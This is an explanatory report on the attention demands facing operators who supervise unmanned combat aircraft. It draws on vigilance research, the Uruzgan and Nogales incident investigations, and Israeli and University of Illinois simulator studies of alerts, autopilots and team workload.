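# One operator, two demands: supervising unmanned combat aircraft while answering alerts

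## The operator's two tasks and why they conflict

An unmanned combat aircraft has no one aboard and can carry and release weapons. One person, the operator, is responsible for supervising it from the ground or another aircraft. When computers do most of the flying, two tasks fill the operator's time, and each takes attention from the other. One is to watch the aircraft, its sensors and its surroundings, sometimes for hours, for a rare event that needs a human decision. The other is to answer alerts, which are signals that a subsystem sends to draw the operator's attention to an event, such as a missile launch or a failing engine.

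The US Navy's UAV Autonomy programme, which covered unmanned surveillance and combat aircraft, made one person responsible for both supervising the aircraft and answering alerts. Mersten's *Airborne Battle Management System & Autonomous Operations UAV Autonomy MMIs* lists the requirements as of fiscal year 2001, when the programme was still defining its aims and the list was "subject to change". One operator was to command several aircraft at once. Equipment on the aircraft was to detect four kinds of event: threats such as anti-aircraft fire, possible collisions, rising terrain on the flight path, and targets of opportunity such as armoured vehicles in the open. It had to alert the operator to any of these within five seconds, with a goal of one second. A single icon was to show the health of the whole aircraft, with details only on request.

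The five seconds run from the event to the alert, and the list gives no figure for the time a person then needs to notice the alert, understand it and act. The list also sets the same deadline for a parked artillery piece as for a missile in the air, so an alert about the less urgent event can interrupt the operator's response to the more urgent one. With several aircraft, alerts become more frequent. If each of four aircraft raised one every ten minutes (an invented rate), the operator would face one every two and a half minutes on average. Mersten warned that multitasking and interruptions could degrade the crews' performance. An interruption here is an event that makes the operator suspend one task for another.

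### The loops that the operator still closes

Engineers describe aircraft control as a set of nested loops. In each loop, a person or a computer measures the current state, compares it with the wanted state and corrects the difference. The innermost loop holds attitude, height and speed. The next is the navigation loop, which takes the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint, on time and clear of threats and closed airspace. The outermost loop is for the mission and payload, and involves pointing the sensors, interpreting the images and deciding whether to release a weapon. A separate health loop runs alongside these and covers the engine, fuel, data link and other systems.

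The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since an aircraft that cannot hold its height cannot follow a route. Someone flying by hand therefore has little attention left for the payload and almost none for system health. On a highly automated aircraft, the computer runs the motion and navigation loops and does the routine health checks. The operator handles the payload loop, at least where it requires judgement, and intervenes in the others when something goes wrong. This arrangement is called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer runs the control loop.

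A chapter from a 1996 US Air Force study, *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, placed supervised operation fourth on a five-level scale from manual work to independent machines. Aircraft fell at different points on that scale. DarkStar's designers meant to automate everything from taxiing onward, while Predator crews took off and landed by hand. The study group still wanted trained pilots in charge, because nobody can foresee every malfunction or enemy action, and because automation usually handles the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones to people. It also listed the difficulties those pilots would face: few of the visual, motion and sound cues available in a cockpit, little time to respond, boredom, and "automation complacency".

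How often the operator must act depends on the arrangement between person and computer. Under a man-in-the-loop arrangement, specified actions need a person's decision. Weapon release is the usual case. The Air Force group thought that authority over lethal weapons "may be reserved for the human", but allowed that a computer might have to engage a ballistic missile just after launch, because no person could respond in time. (Mersten uses the phrase for something else, a simulation in which a real person takes part.)

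Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time. Consent takes more of the operator's attention because each proposal needs a response, and more aircraft make more proposals. Exception takes less attention, but silence then counts as approval, even if the operator was looking at another screen. At minimum, the Navy's list called for a pre-programmed manoeuvre that the operator could start easily. Its objective went further than management by exception, with the aircraft starting the manoeuvre by itself and no mention of a veto.

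### Why watching fails

Sustained attention, or vigilance, means watching for rare or faint events over a long period. Its experimental study began because airborne radar operators in the Royal Air Force were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

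Mackworth built the Clock Test as a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one a second, and the observer had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes sessions of one hour, two hours, and two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detections had dropped steeply by the second half-hour and stayed low to the end, but the break restored them fully. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for a fall in detection, or a slowing of response, over the course of a session.

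One of Mackworth's variations comes close to the operator's situation. Observers watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour, they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered performance overall, but performance rose sharply when it came. Either the ring or the encouragement could explain the rise, though there is some reason to credit the ring. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, note that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect in Mackworth's work. They also describe a later experiment in which a thirty-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detections and the slowing of responses.

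Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why observers miss signals. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, which signal detection theory describes as a more conservative criterion. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found instead that observers become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from non-signals. The theory measures sensitivity as d′, the distance between the distributions of evidence for signal and non-signal, divided by their standard deviation. Jerison and Pickett suggested that the observer may sometimes not attend to the display at all. The difference matters for the design of alerts because a loud alert can draw back an operator who has looked away, but it does less for one who saw the faint trace and decided that it was nothing.

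### Drained or bored

Researchers also disagree about why performance declines. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sorts the theories into two families. Overload theories, also called resource theories, hold that watching is effortful and depletes a finite pool of mental resources. Underload theories hold that watching is so monotonous that attention drifts to unrelated matters. Early underload theories attributed the decline to falling arousal, but this did not explain why people find a dull watch tiring and stressful. Later ones attribute it to mind wandering or "mindlessness", a routine way of responding without effortful attention.

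If mindlessness caused the decline in detections during a watch, a watch that encourages it should feel easier. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this with 64 students, who inspected images of parts for fifty minutes at twenty a minute. One part in twenty was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed for every good part and held back for a faulty one, a procedure that other psychologists had devised to make responding routine. Detections fell over time in both groups. Both groups rated the workload almost equally high, far above the ratings of people who only sorted cards, and ended the session more worried and distressed than the card sorters. These results are hard to reconcile with mindlessness. But both groups also reported less engagement than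 the card sorters, and fighting off boredom may itself be hard work, so the ratings do not rule out underload.

Other evidence is also divided. Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, found that off-task thoughts were associated with overall performance but not with the decrement, which favours depletion as the cause. However, *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a paper on brain stimulation, cites work in which self-reported mindlessness predicted worse performance when targets were infrequent. Grier's students encountered a faulty part about once a minute, whereas an operator on a quiet patrol may see no targets for hours. Resource theory therefore probably describes busy watches better than quiet ones.

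The two accounts lead to different predictions about the effect of an added alert. If watching drains resources, an alert is one more demand on them. It should help only to the extent that it lets the operator rest from searching, and it should hurt most when answering it uses the same faculties as watching, as when someone scanning a map has to search a second map. If the problem is monotony, an alert should relieve it and bring attention back to the task, and the attention of the operator with the fewest alerts should drift the most.

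Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested the role of depletion. They had 521 students watch for a small oval that sometimes appeared slightly farther than usual from the centre of the screen. Partway through, each student spent a 1.76-minute gap in one of five ways. The table gives the change in response time from before the gap to after it.

| Activity during the gap | Change in response time |
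|---|---|
| Rest | 12 ms faster |
| Memory task with letters | 4 ms slower (not significant) |
| Memory task with positions on the screen | 18 ms slower |
| Watching for a target letter | 25 ms slower |
| The same watch, unbroken | 41 ms slower |

The order by accuracy was the same, except that the position task and the letter watch swapped places. Resource theory had predicted that the order would be one of two, out of 120 possible, and each measure matched one of them. On this evidence, an alert that requires a spoken or verbal answer should disrupt a visual watch less than one that requires more visual search. The experiment has a major limitation when applied to aircraft, however. The ovals stopped during the interruption, so nobody could miss one, but an aircraft keeps flying while its operator deals with an alert. The whole watch also lasted only about seven minutes.

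The effect of an interruption also depends on the operator's workload. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, review experiments by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks and worsened them on complex ones. People doing simple tasks had been filling their spare capacity with other things, and the interruptions made them concentrate, which is consistent with theories of underload. In Latorella's own study, air traffic instructions interrupted airline pilots' procedures during descent and approach in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. The interrupted procedures were about 53 per cent more likely to contain errors. Pilots on approach are far busier than an operator on a quiet patrol, but perhaps no busier than one in the middle of an attack, and a single sortie can include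 both a quiet patrol and an attack.

### The dilemma, step by step

Without alerts, the operator must watch every loop on every aircraft for events that may never come. Writing about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The half-hour figure comes from Mackworth, but attention can decline sooner. Helton and Russell chose their task because performance on it declines in under five minutes.

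With alerts, the operator no longer has to search for each fault, but has to break off from other work whenever one sounds. Handling an alert has several stages, from noticing it to finding one's place again in the interrupted work, and monitoring suffers during all of them. Alerts are also unevenly spaced. After hours with none, an aircraft under fire could raise a threat warning, a terrain warning and a change in the health icon within seconds of one another. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), on people who supervise ground and aerial vehicles, describes the same pattern outside combat, in which long routine monitoring leads to disengagement and a rare hazard then abruptly increases demand just when the person has to intervene quickly.

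When alerts are reliable, the operator learns that little happens while they are silent, and looks less. Researchers call this reliance, the readiness to assume that all is well when there is no alert. They distinguish it from compliance, the readiness to act when an alert sounds. Some reliance is sensible because it frees attention for the payload, but it fails when the alert system misses an event, since only the operator's own monitoring could then catch it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) draws on earlier research to report that operators monitor systems less as those systems become more reliable, and that people in monitoring roles detect failures later and need time to reconstruct the system's state before they can intervene. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working properly, but her remedy, "if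 necessary even alarms on alarms", adds to the interruptions.

She also indicated how long that reconstruction can take. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An aircraft operator has different things to learn, and perhaps fewer of them, so the figure will not transfer exactly. But an operator who has stopped monitoring the aircraft and then hears an alert must decide without any such preparation, and cutting the alert time from five seconds to one does not provide it.

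## Predator and Reaper crews: long watches, messages and warnings

US crews have flown the Predator and the larger Reaper, both unmanned combat aircraft, long enough to leave a record of what goes wrong. Each aircraft has a crew of at least two. The pilot flies it and, if it is armed, releases the weapons. The sensor operator aims the camera and, for a strike, the laser that guides the missile. The pilot's job is closer to that of the operator described in the previous section, but neither crew member does all of that job. Air Force crews also work with an intelligence analyst and with screeners, analysts who watch the same video from another base.

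US Customs and Border Protection flies an unarmed version of the Reaper, which the manufacturer calls the Predator B. In 2006 it divided the work in the same way: a contractor's pilot flew from one console and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from another. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), on a crash in 2006, missions typically lasted 14 hours and the pilots swapped every couple of hours. One pilot's ten-hour night shift had two turns of two hours at the controls, six hours apart.

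During a watch, crews receive typed chat messages from screeners and command posts, radio calls from troops and other aircraft, and console warnings about the aircraft or the console itself. Unlike listening to the radio, reading chat requires them to look away from the video.

Whether crews find the work dull or exhausting depends on how much each person has to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of simulator studies with experienced Israeli military operators. In one study of six operators, pairs who shared two aircraft called the mission calm to the point of boredom, while those who handled both alone called it challenging but not overloading. In another, five operators checked the health readings of five aircraft against a paper checklist and found the work exhausting within an hour. These studies were small and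 included no weapons or night shifts, so they probably understate the fatigue of a real patrol. Other simulator studies, discussed later, measured longer watches under controlled conditions.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US forces attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A Predator crew at a base in Nevada had watched the convoy and described it to a Special Forces commander on the ground, who believed the vehicles were bringing insurgents to outflank him. The crew did not fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident* notes that an Army Kiowa helicopter made the attack.

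The drone crew tracked the convoy for about three and a half hours according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, or more than four according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). Screeners in Florida, the crew of an AC-130 gunship and the troops on the ground were also trying to decide whether the convoy was hostile.

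Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), his team found that the Predator crew reported inaccurately, and ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan failed to analyse the situation or to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. As a result, the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the investigators as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate" and unprofessional.

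Stars and Stripes reported that observers had noticed two children before the strike. In signal detection terms, the error resembles a shifted criterion more than a loss of sensitivity, because the evidence was available and the crew favoured one interpretation of it.

The released findings do not mention workload, boredom or the volume of messages. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, responded with training in counterinsurgency scenarios and a common terminology for stressful operations. He also reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. The US Air Force (2010) summarised the report as describing problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, both on the ground and in the air.

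The argument that the crew's attention was divided comes from later commentary. *Geographical Imaginations*, a blog that cites the investigation file, reconstructs the minutes in which the critical messages arrived. According to its *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the AC-130's commander warned at 5.31 a.m. that he was almost out of fuel. He left at 5.34, and the Predator pilot told his crew, "so it's us". Between 5.34 and 5.37 the screeners sent chat messages about a weapon and about a child, and the crew doubted the report of a child. By then, according to the blog's *Post-Atomic Eyes*, the screeners' commander in Florida had doubled the staffing of every position on his team.

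If that timing is right, the most important message reached the crew just after theirs had become the only aircraft on watch. The crew read the message and disputed it, so a louder or better-timed alert might have changed nothing. Overload could still have contributed. Operators in a simulation of Tomahawk missile control became fixated on chat, as a later section describes. Doubling the number of screeners did not help much, because two or three people in Nevada still had to weigh whatever the larger team noticed.

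The same difficulty arose in August 2021, when US forces in Kabul killed civilians after following a car for eight hours. *Fact sheet investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), the official account of these civilian casualties in Afghanistan, attributes them to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the teams operating the aircraft could give context to the cell directing the strike only through secure chat. Careful study of the video later revealed a child in view two minutes before the strike. In both cases chat interrupted the people making the decision, but it also let other observers correct them. Holding back messages to avoid interruptions would have made such corrections harder.

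### Nogales, April 2006

The sequence of events is much clearer in the loss of a customs Predator B near Nogales, Arizona. It began with the layout of the control station, which had two nearly identical consoles. On the pilot's console, the condition lever controlled the engine. The forward position let fuel flow, the middle position cut it off, and the aft position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the camera console, where the lever would then control the engine.

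The pilot took over at 3 a.m. on 25 April, after a briefing that he described as normal. Soon afterwards, his lower screen went blank, then came back with its data frozen. The checklist required a person at each console, with a technician acting as co-pilot, and required the pilot to match the levers before transferring control. The Border Patrol agent at the camera console left the control station. The pilot moved to that console by himself and, in what he called a "hurry", transferred control without using the checklist. The lever there was in the middle position, so the transfer shut off the fuel.

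He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He and the technician thought the second console might have frozen too, so they cut the data link, which should have made the aircraft climb and fly a pre-programmed route until someone restored contact. Without an engine, it could not climb. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna and crashed at about 3.50, within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

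An alarm had sounded when the engine stopped, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the loss of the satellite link. His guess was reasonable, because the aircraft did shut down that link to save battery power once the engine had stopped. He may have correctly identified the lost link and so missed the more serious engine failure.

The displays gave the pilot little help. The camera console did not normally show engine data on its upper screen, since a camera operator has no use for it. The lower screen showed faults, but it mixed them with several other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the customs service, concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. It recommended distinct visual and aural warnings of critical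 faults, presented in order of urgency.

The Board named the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station, rather than the alarm. The customs service had required an instructor to be there because the pilot had not yet received full approval, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot called him by mobile phone. The Board listed repeated console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by the customs service as contributing factors.

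The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before take-off on the day of the flight. Staff had come to treat the freezes as routine and restarted the system each time. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records listed no specific practice in switching consoles. The engine of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had stopped in the same way in 2004, but that crew restarted it.

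The pilot lost track of what the engine was doing while he dealt with a fault. The evidence for this distraction is much stronger than the evidence for fatigue or a lapse in watching, neither of which the Board listed as a probable cause or contributing factor. The hour was late and he had been on duty since the previous evening, but his current turn at the controls had lasted less than an hour. The Board concluded that one pilot might manage a routine flight but be quickly overloaded in an emergency, and it asked for a backup pilot, or an equivalent safeguard, to be readily available.

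### What mishap counts can and cannot tell

Published mishap analyses show less about how often attention fails than about overall mishap rates and errors in take-off and landing. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, report that US military unmanned aircraft had mishap rates several times those of crewed aircraft, and in some cases more than thirty times. They also cite an accident analysis by Williams, in which errors in take-off and landing made up 67 per cent of human-factors accidents for the Hunter and 78 per cent for the Pioneer.

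A pilot standing beside the runway steers both of those aircraft with a joystick. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, pushing the stick right sends it to the pilot's left. The figures therefore mostly concern awkward manual control, which a highly automated aircraft avoids, and include little about long watches or alerts.

Many analysts code accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation. The Nogales accident had causes at every level. The pilot skipped a checklist, the alarm was ambiguous, the instructor was elsewhere, and the organisation tolerated a failing console. The US Defense Department's version has separate codes for inattention, fixation on one thing, overload and distraction. Fixation, overload or distraction could each describe the pilot, as could a habit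 carried over from the older Predator. Nobody recorded where he was looking, so the choice depends largely on the coder's judgement.

Mishap records also leave out most surveillance errors. They usually cover accidents in which an aircraft was damaged or someone was hurt during its operation. The Predator over Uruzgan flew home intact, so a count of aircraft mishaps would miss one of the best-known failures involving a Predator crew. It would also miss every target that a bored sensor operator failed to notice. A low count of attention failures in these records is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

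### Splitting the work among people

The oldest remedy is to assign watching and flying to different people and to relieve them before they tire. Porat and colleagues first studied how many aircraft one person could handle, and later studied how to distribute missions among several people. The participants were all experienced operators, working in a laboratory fitted out as a control room.

The first study covered only the health of the aircraft. With a paper checklist and a display that showed one aircraft at a time, an operator needed five minutes to check each aircraft, so checking five would have taken 25 minutes. Tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average. The researchers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked each reading as normal, warning or fault. Operators then noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft.

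With a single icon for each aircraft and an alert for straying off course, the five operators managed 15 to 17 aircraft. The US Navy's 2001 list had called for much the same display. Adding graphs of each reading over time cut the search for a fault's source to under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, but operators could then manage only ten aircraft because they spent longer investigating each fault. Operators can therefore use the attention saved by a better alert to study the extra information about it. The same five people tested each version in turn, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

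Watching video from several aircraft at once was much harder. In the second study, ten operators tried to use three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each run lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two of them at the same time. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end.

The third study compared teams with single operators at a simpler job, in which they reported vehicles entering and leaving a building and followed suspicious ones. Some single operators had extra tools, such as one that moved the camera automatically through a list of points. Six operators worked with two aircraft and eight with three.

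| Aircraft | Who controlled them | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Vehicles reported more than once | Time to settle into the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two operators | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 min |
| Two | One operator | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 min |
| Two | One operator with tools | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
| Three | Three operators | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 min |
| Three | One operator with tools | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |

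With two aircraft, a second person barely improved detection and increased duplicate reports. With three, the team missed fewer vehicles, but a quarter of its reports were duplicates and it took almost four times as long to settle. With four, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, while teams of four talked constantly. Only single operators had the tools, so the comparison does not show what a team with equally good tools could do. Porat and colleagues concluded that teams need their own aids and developed one that shows each operator which aircraft has the best view of a target.

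These studies do not quite test the division between pilot and sensor operator, because each team member in the third had an aircraft. A fourth study came closer, although it used a slow ground vehicle patrolling a border fence. It compared a single operator with a team of two, in which one person drove and answered alerts about the vehicle's health while the other watched for hazards. With one operator instead of two, the average time to identify an obstacle rose from four seconds to seven, and missed obstacles rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

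Separating the tasks therefore protected the watch, but it also added a delay, because the observer had to tell the driver to stop and the driver was sometimes slow to do so. Only six people took part in the two-person version and three in the other, and about a hundred events occurred in an hour, far more than on a quiet patrol. Driving also takes more attention than supervising an aircraft that flies itself, so a second person on one highly automated aircraft probably helps less in routine flight, though perhaps not in an emergency like the one at Nogales.

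Rotation limits the length of each watch, but it needs still more people. The pilot at Nogales was due to spend four hours of a ten-hour shift at the controls. At that rate, keeping one aircraft in the air around the clock takes six pilots and six sensor operators a day, not counting cover for days off. Doubling each person's time at the controls would halve those numbers but make each watch longer.

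Each change of pilot also requires a handover. The briefing before the Nogales crash seems to have been adequate, but the new pilot had little time to get a feel for the flight before the console failed. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, and pilots who swap every two hours would have to come in early many times in a 14-hour mission.

Adding a backup pilot on the same rota would raise the daily total from twelve people to eighteen. The NTSB asked only that the backup pilot be readily available, so that person could do other work in the meantime. Waiting at a spare console for a fault would be even duller than flying the aircraft, and pairs in the Israeli simulator were already bored when each pair had one aircraft to control.

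## The Illinois pilot simulations: what each task costs the other

The US Army's Hunter and Shadow surveillance aircraft each needed one operator to fly and another to run the camera. In the early 2000s, the Army wanted one person to do both jobs, and later to do them for several aircraft. Researchers at the University of Illinois, working under an Army contract, built a simulator to measure how much this would hurt performance on each job.

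*Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) tested 18 aviation students, all licensed pilots, with a single aircraft. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) tested 36 such students with one aircraft and with two. (The abstract gives 24, but the statistics fit 36.) A 2005 journal article by the same three researchers, *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, also has 36 pilots and one or two aircraft. It probably reports the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

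### Three tasks on one screen

A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes each. Each leg ended at an easily visible building, and the pilot had to fly there and report on the tanks or helicopters beside it. On the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for the leg's one camouflaged bunker, which was so faint that a pilot generally had to look straight at it to notice it. Meanwhile, four gauges in a corner of the screen moved slowly up and down. When one drifted into the red, the pilot had about thirty seconds to press a button, identify the gauge and type in the aircraft's position. This happened eight times per mission in the 2002 experiment.

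The aircraft held its height and speed automatically, and flew straight unless the pilot twisted the joystick. The pilot therefore had less to do than someone flying by hand, but still had to navigate.

The researchers compared three versions of the control station. In the basic version, all the information was visual and the pilot steered. In the sound version, an alarm announced each gauge failure and a voice read out the instructions for each leg. In the autopilot version, the pilot typed in the coordinates and the aircraft flew straight to them, but no alarm announced gauge failures. Every pilot in the 2002 experiment used all three versions. In the 2003 experiment, each pilot used only one, with twelve pilots per version.

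### What the pilots missed

Without help, the pilots missed a lot even with one aircraft. In 2002 they found fewer than half of the bunkers. More than a quarter never appeared on the screen because the pilot had strayed from the direct route, and the pilots missed over a third of those that did.

Each task interfered with the other, but dealing with a gauge failure harmed the search for bunkers more than inspecting a bunker harmed the gauge task. Pilots found 50 per cent of bunkers in ordinary flight but only 17 per cent of those that appeared just after a gauge failure. They noticed 85 per cent of gauge failures in ordinary flight and 72 per cent while inspecting a bunker. One likely reason for the difference is that a gauge stayed in the red for thirty seconds, whereas a bunker slid out of view as the aircraft flew on.

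Both figures rest on few events, since each pilot met only one or two gauge failures of each kind per mission. The loss of bunkers was statistically reliable, but the drop in gauge detection is less certain, because detection did not differ reliably between phases of flight when Wickens and Dixon pooled the three versions. Response times did differ. Compared with ordinary flight, pilots took seven seconds longer to deal with a gauge failure while inspecting a bunker and ten seconds longer while inspecting an assigned building. These times included typing in the position, so pilots may have noticed the failure late or typed slowly.

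The missions were also long enough for a vigilance decrement to appear. Pilots found about as many bunkers in the second half of a mission as in the first, but in the basic version their course errors grew by 61 per cent. Wickens and Dixon suggested that the cause was fatigue, lost concentration or a gradual shift of effort from steering to monitoring. If effort did shift, the steady detection rate would hide a decline in the pilots' overall capacity.

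The 2003 experiment added a second aircraft on a separate monitor. The table gives the average results.

| Measure | One aircraft: basic | One: sound | One: autopilot | Two aircraft: basic | Two: sound | Two: autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% | 45% | 92% | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Gauge failures noticed | 85% | 92% | 93% | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to notice a gauge failure | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
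| Time to correct it once noticed | 11.4 s | 9.4 s | 11.8 s | 10.7 s | 9.8 s | 11.1 s |
| Time to report on a bunker | 18.8 s | 19.9 s | 18.9 s | 22.3 s | 21.0 s | 17.4 s |
| Time to report on an assigned building | 28.8 s | 21.9 s | 21.2 s | 29.1 s | 26.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Correct reports on assigned buildings | 86% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 88% |
| Course error | 2,785 m | 2,775 m | 0 m | 2,796 m | 2,766 m | 0 m |

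Adding an aircraft did not measurably worsen steering or the reports on assigned buildings, apparently because the pilots protected the work they thought mattered most. The search for bunkers suffered most, with performance falling by 13 to 17 percentage points in every version. Pilots also asked more often to see or hear their instructions again. In the basic version they did so 2.9 times per leg with one aircraft and about 4.2 times with two, if the published figure of 41.63 is a total for ten legs.

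### What the sound and the autopilot changed

The alarm mainly helped pilots notice gauge failures. It halved the time they took to notice one when they had one aircraft, and cut it by almost two-thirds when they had two. A second aircraft also no longer impaired detection, since pilots with the alarm noticed failures about as quickly and at least as often with two aircraft as with one. They also needed fewer repeats of the spoken instructions, probably because they could listen while looking elsewhere.

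Bunker detection improved little. In 2002 the sound version raised it by eight percentage points, but the gain came entirely from bunkers that appeared just after a gauge failure, where detection was 34 points higher than in the basic version. The pilots had dealt with the gauge five or six seconds sooner and were looking at the camera picture again in time. Not having to check the gauges did not help them find bunkers at other times.

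Wickens and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the alarm did not harm the visual tasks. Their averages leave some doubt, because pilots in the sound version found 12 percentage points fewer bunkers than those in the basic version, with either one aircraft or two. The difference was not statistically reliable, but with twelve pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real harm. The 2002 comparison is better evidence because the same pilots used both versions, and it showed a small gain with the alarm. Other experiments that Wickens and colleagues review found that a sound can pull attention away from a visual task and worsen performance on it.

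The autopilot helped the search far more. In 2002 it raised detection from 42 to 90 per cent of all bunkers. Part of that gain was artificial, since every bunker lay on the straight line that the autopilot flew. Among bunkers that appeared on the screen, detection still rose from 66 to 90 per cent. In 2003 the corresponding rate rose from 76 to 92 per cent with one aircraft, a gain that was only marginally reliable, and from 52 to 79 per cent with two.

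The autopilot had a weaker effect on gauge monitoring. Pilots noticed more failures with it in the 2002 experiment, though only in some phases of flight, and the increase in the 2003 experiment was not reliable. They did not respond faster in either experiment. The autopilot did not measurably harm any task, but it never failed during the experiments.

An unmanned combat aircraft that flies its own route most resembles the autopilot version with one aircraft, in which pilots found over 90 per cent of the bunkers and of the gauge failures. So much of the loss in the basic version came from steering, which the operator of such an aircraft rarely does. Pilots using the autopilot still took about eight seconds to notice a gauge failure without an alarm, so adding one would probably help, but neither experiment combined an alarm with the autopilot. The alarm tested also never missed a failure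 or sounded falsely, and a follow-up with unreliable alerts, covered in the next section, gave less encouraging results.

### Cognitive tunnelling

In the 2002 simulation, the alarm stopped helping once pilots began inspecting a target. They did not notice a reliably larger share of failures with the alarm than without it, and they responded no faster. The researchers attributed this to cognitive tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one task and neglects the others for longer than their importance justifies.

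The inspection was hard enough to make this plausible. While the aircraft circled the target, the pilot zoomed in to as much as 100x magnification, kept the target in view, counted the weapons and worked out which side of the building they were on by compass direction. The picture rotated as the aircraft turned. Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gugerty and Brooks in which drone pilots judged such directions correctly less than half the time at some camera angles, even with no other task to do.

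The 2002 results could not show whether the pilots failed to take in the alarm or heard it and chose to finish the inspection. In the 2003 experiment, the best-performing pilot in each group of six won $10 and the runner-up $5. This time, pilots with the alarm noticed almost all gauge failures, including those that occurred during an inspection. Their average time to notice a failure varied by only two or three seconds between phases of flight. Wickens and colleagues concluded that tunnelling may be a strategy rather than a fixed limit, and that pilots can abandon it if they have a reason to.

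That conclusion is reasonable but not secure. Every pilot in 2003 could win a prize, so the evidence for the effect of prizes comes from comparing two experiments with different designs. There were also too few gauge failures of each kind to test detection statistically. A study by Kerstholt and colleagues, reviewed by Wickens and colleagues, offers some support. People supervising four systems could temporarily stabilise a faulty one while they dealt with another fault. Most repaired one fault at a time instead, but some behaved close to optimally, which nobody should have managed if tunnelling were a fixed limit. An operator in combat has stronger reasons than a $10 prize to respond to an alarm, but also to keep looking at the target.

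### One channel, one supply or several

The Illinois team used these results to test three theories of how people do two things at once. The theories differ on what should happen when a sound replaces a visual alert during a visual search.

| Theory | What limits the operator | Expected effect of the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Only one task can advance at a time | The alert must wait for a break in the search, or the search must stop for the alert |
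| Single resource | All tasks draw on one supply of mental effort | No gain merely from using the ears, because only the total difficulty matters |
| Multiple resources | Seeing and hearing draw partly on separate supplies | The operator can hear the alert while still searching |

Multiple-resource theory, which Wickens helped to develop, also separates perceiving and thinking from responding, spatial from verbal material, and central from peripheral vision. In this theory, perceiving and thinking draw on the same resources, so a demanding inspection can cancel the benefit of a sound. The theory is therefore compatible with both the alarm's failure in 2002 and its success in 2003, which makes it harder to refute. The single-channel theory is also flexible. If the channel is only the small area of sharp central vision, a sound should help because hearing it does not require that area.

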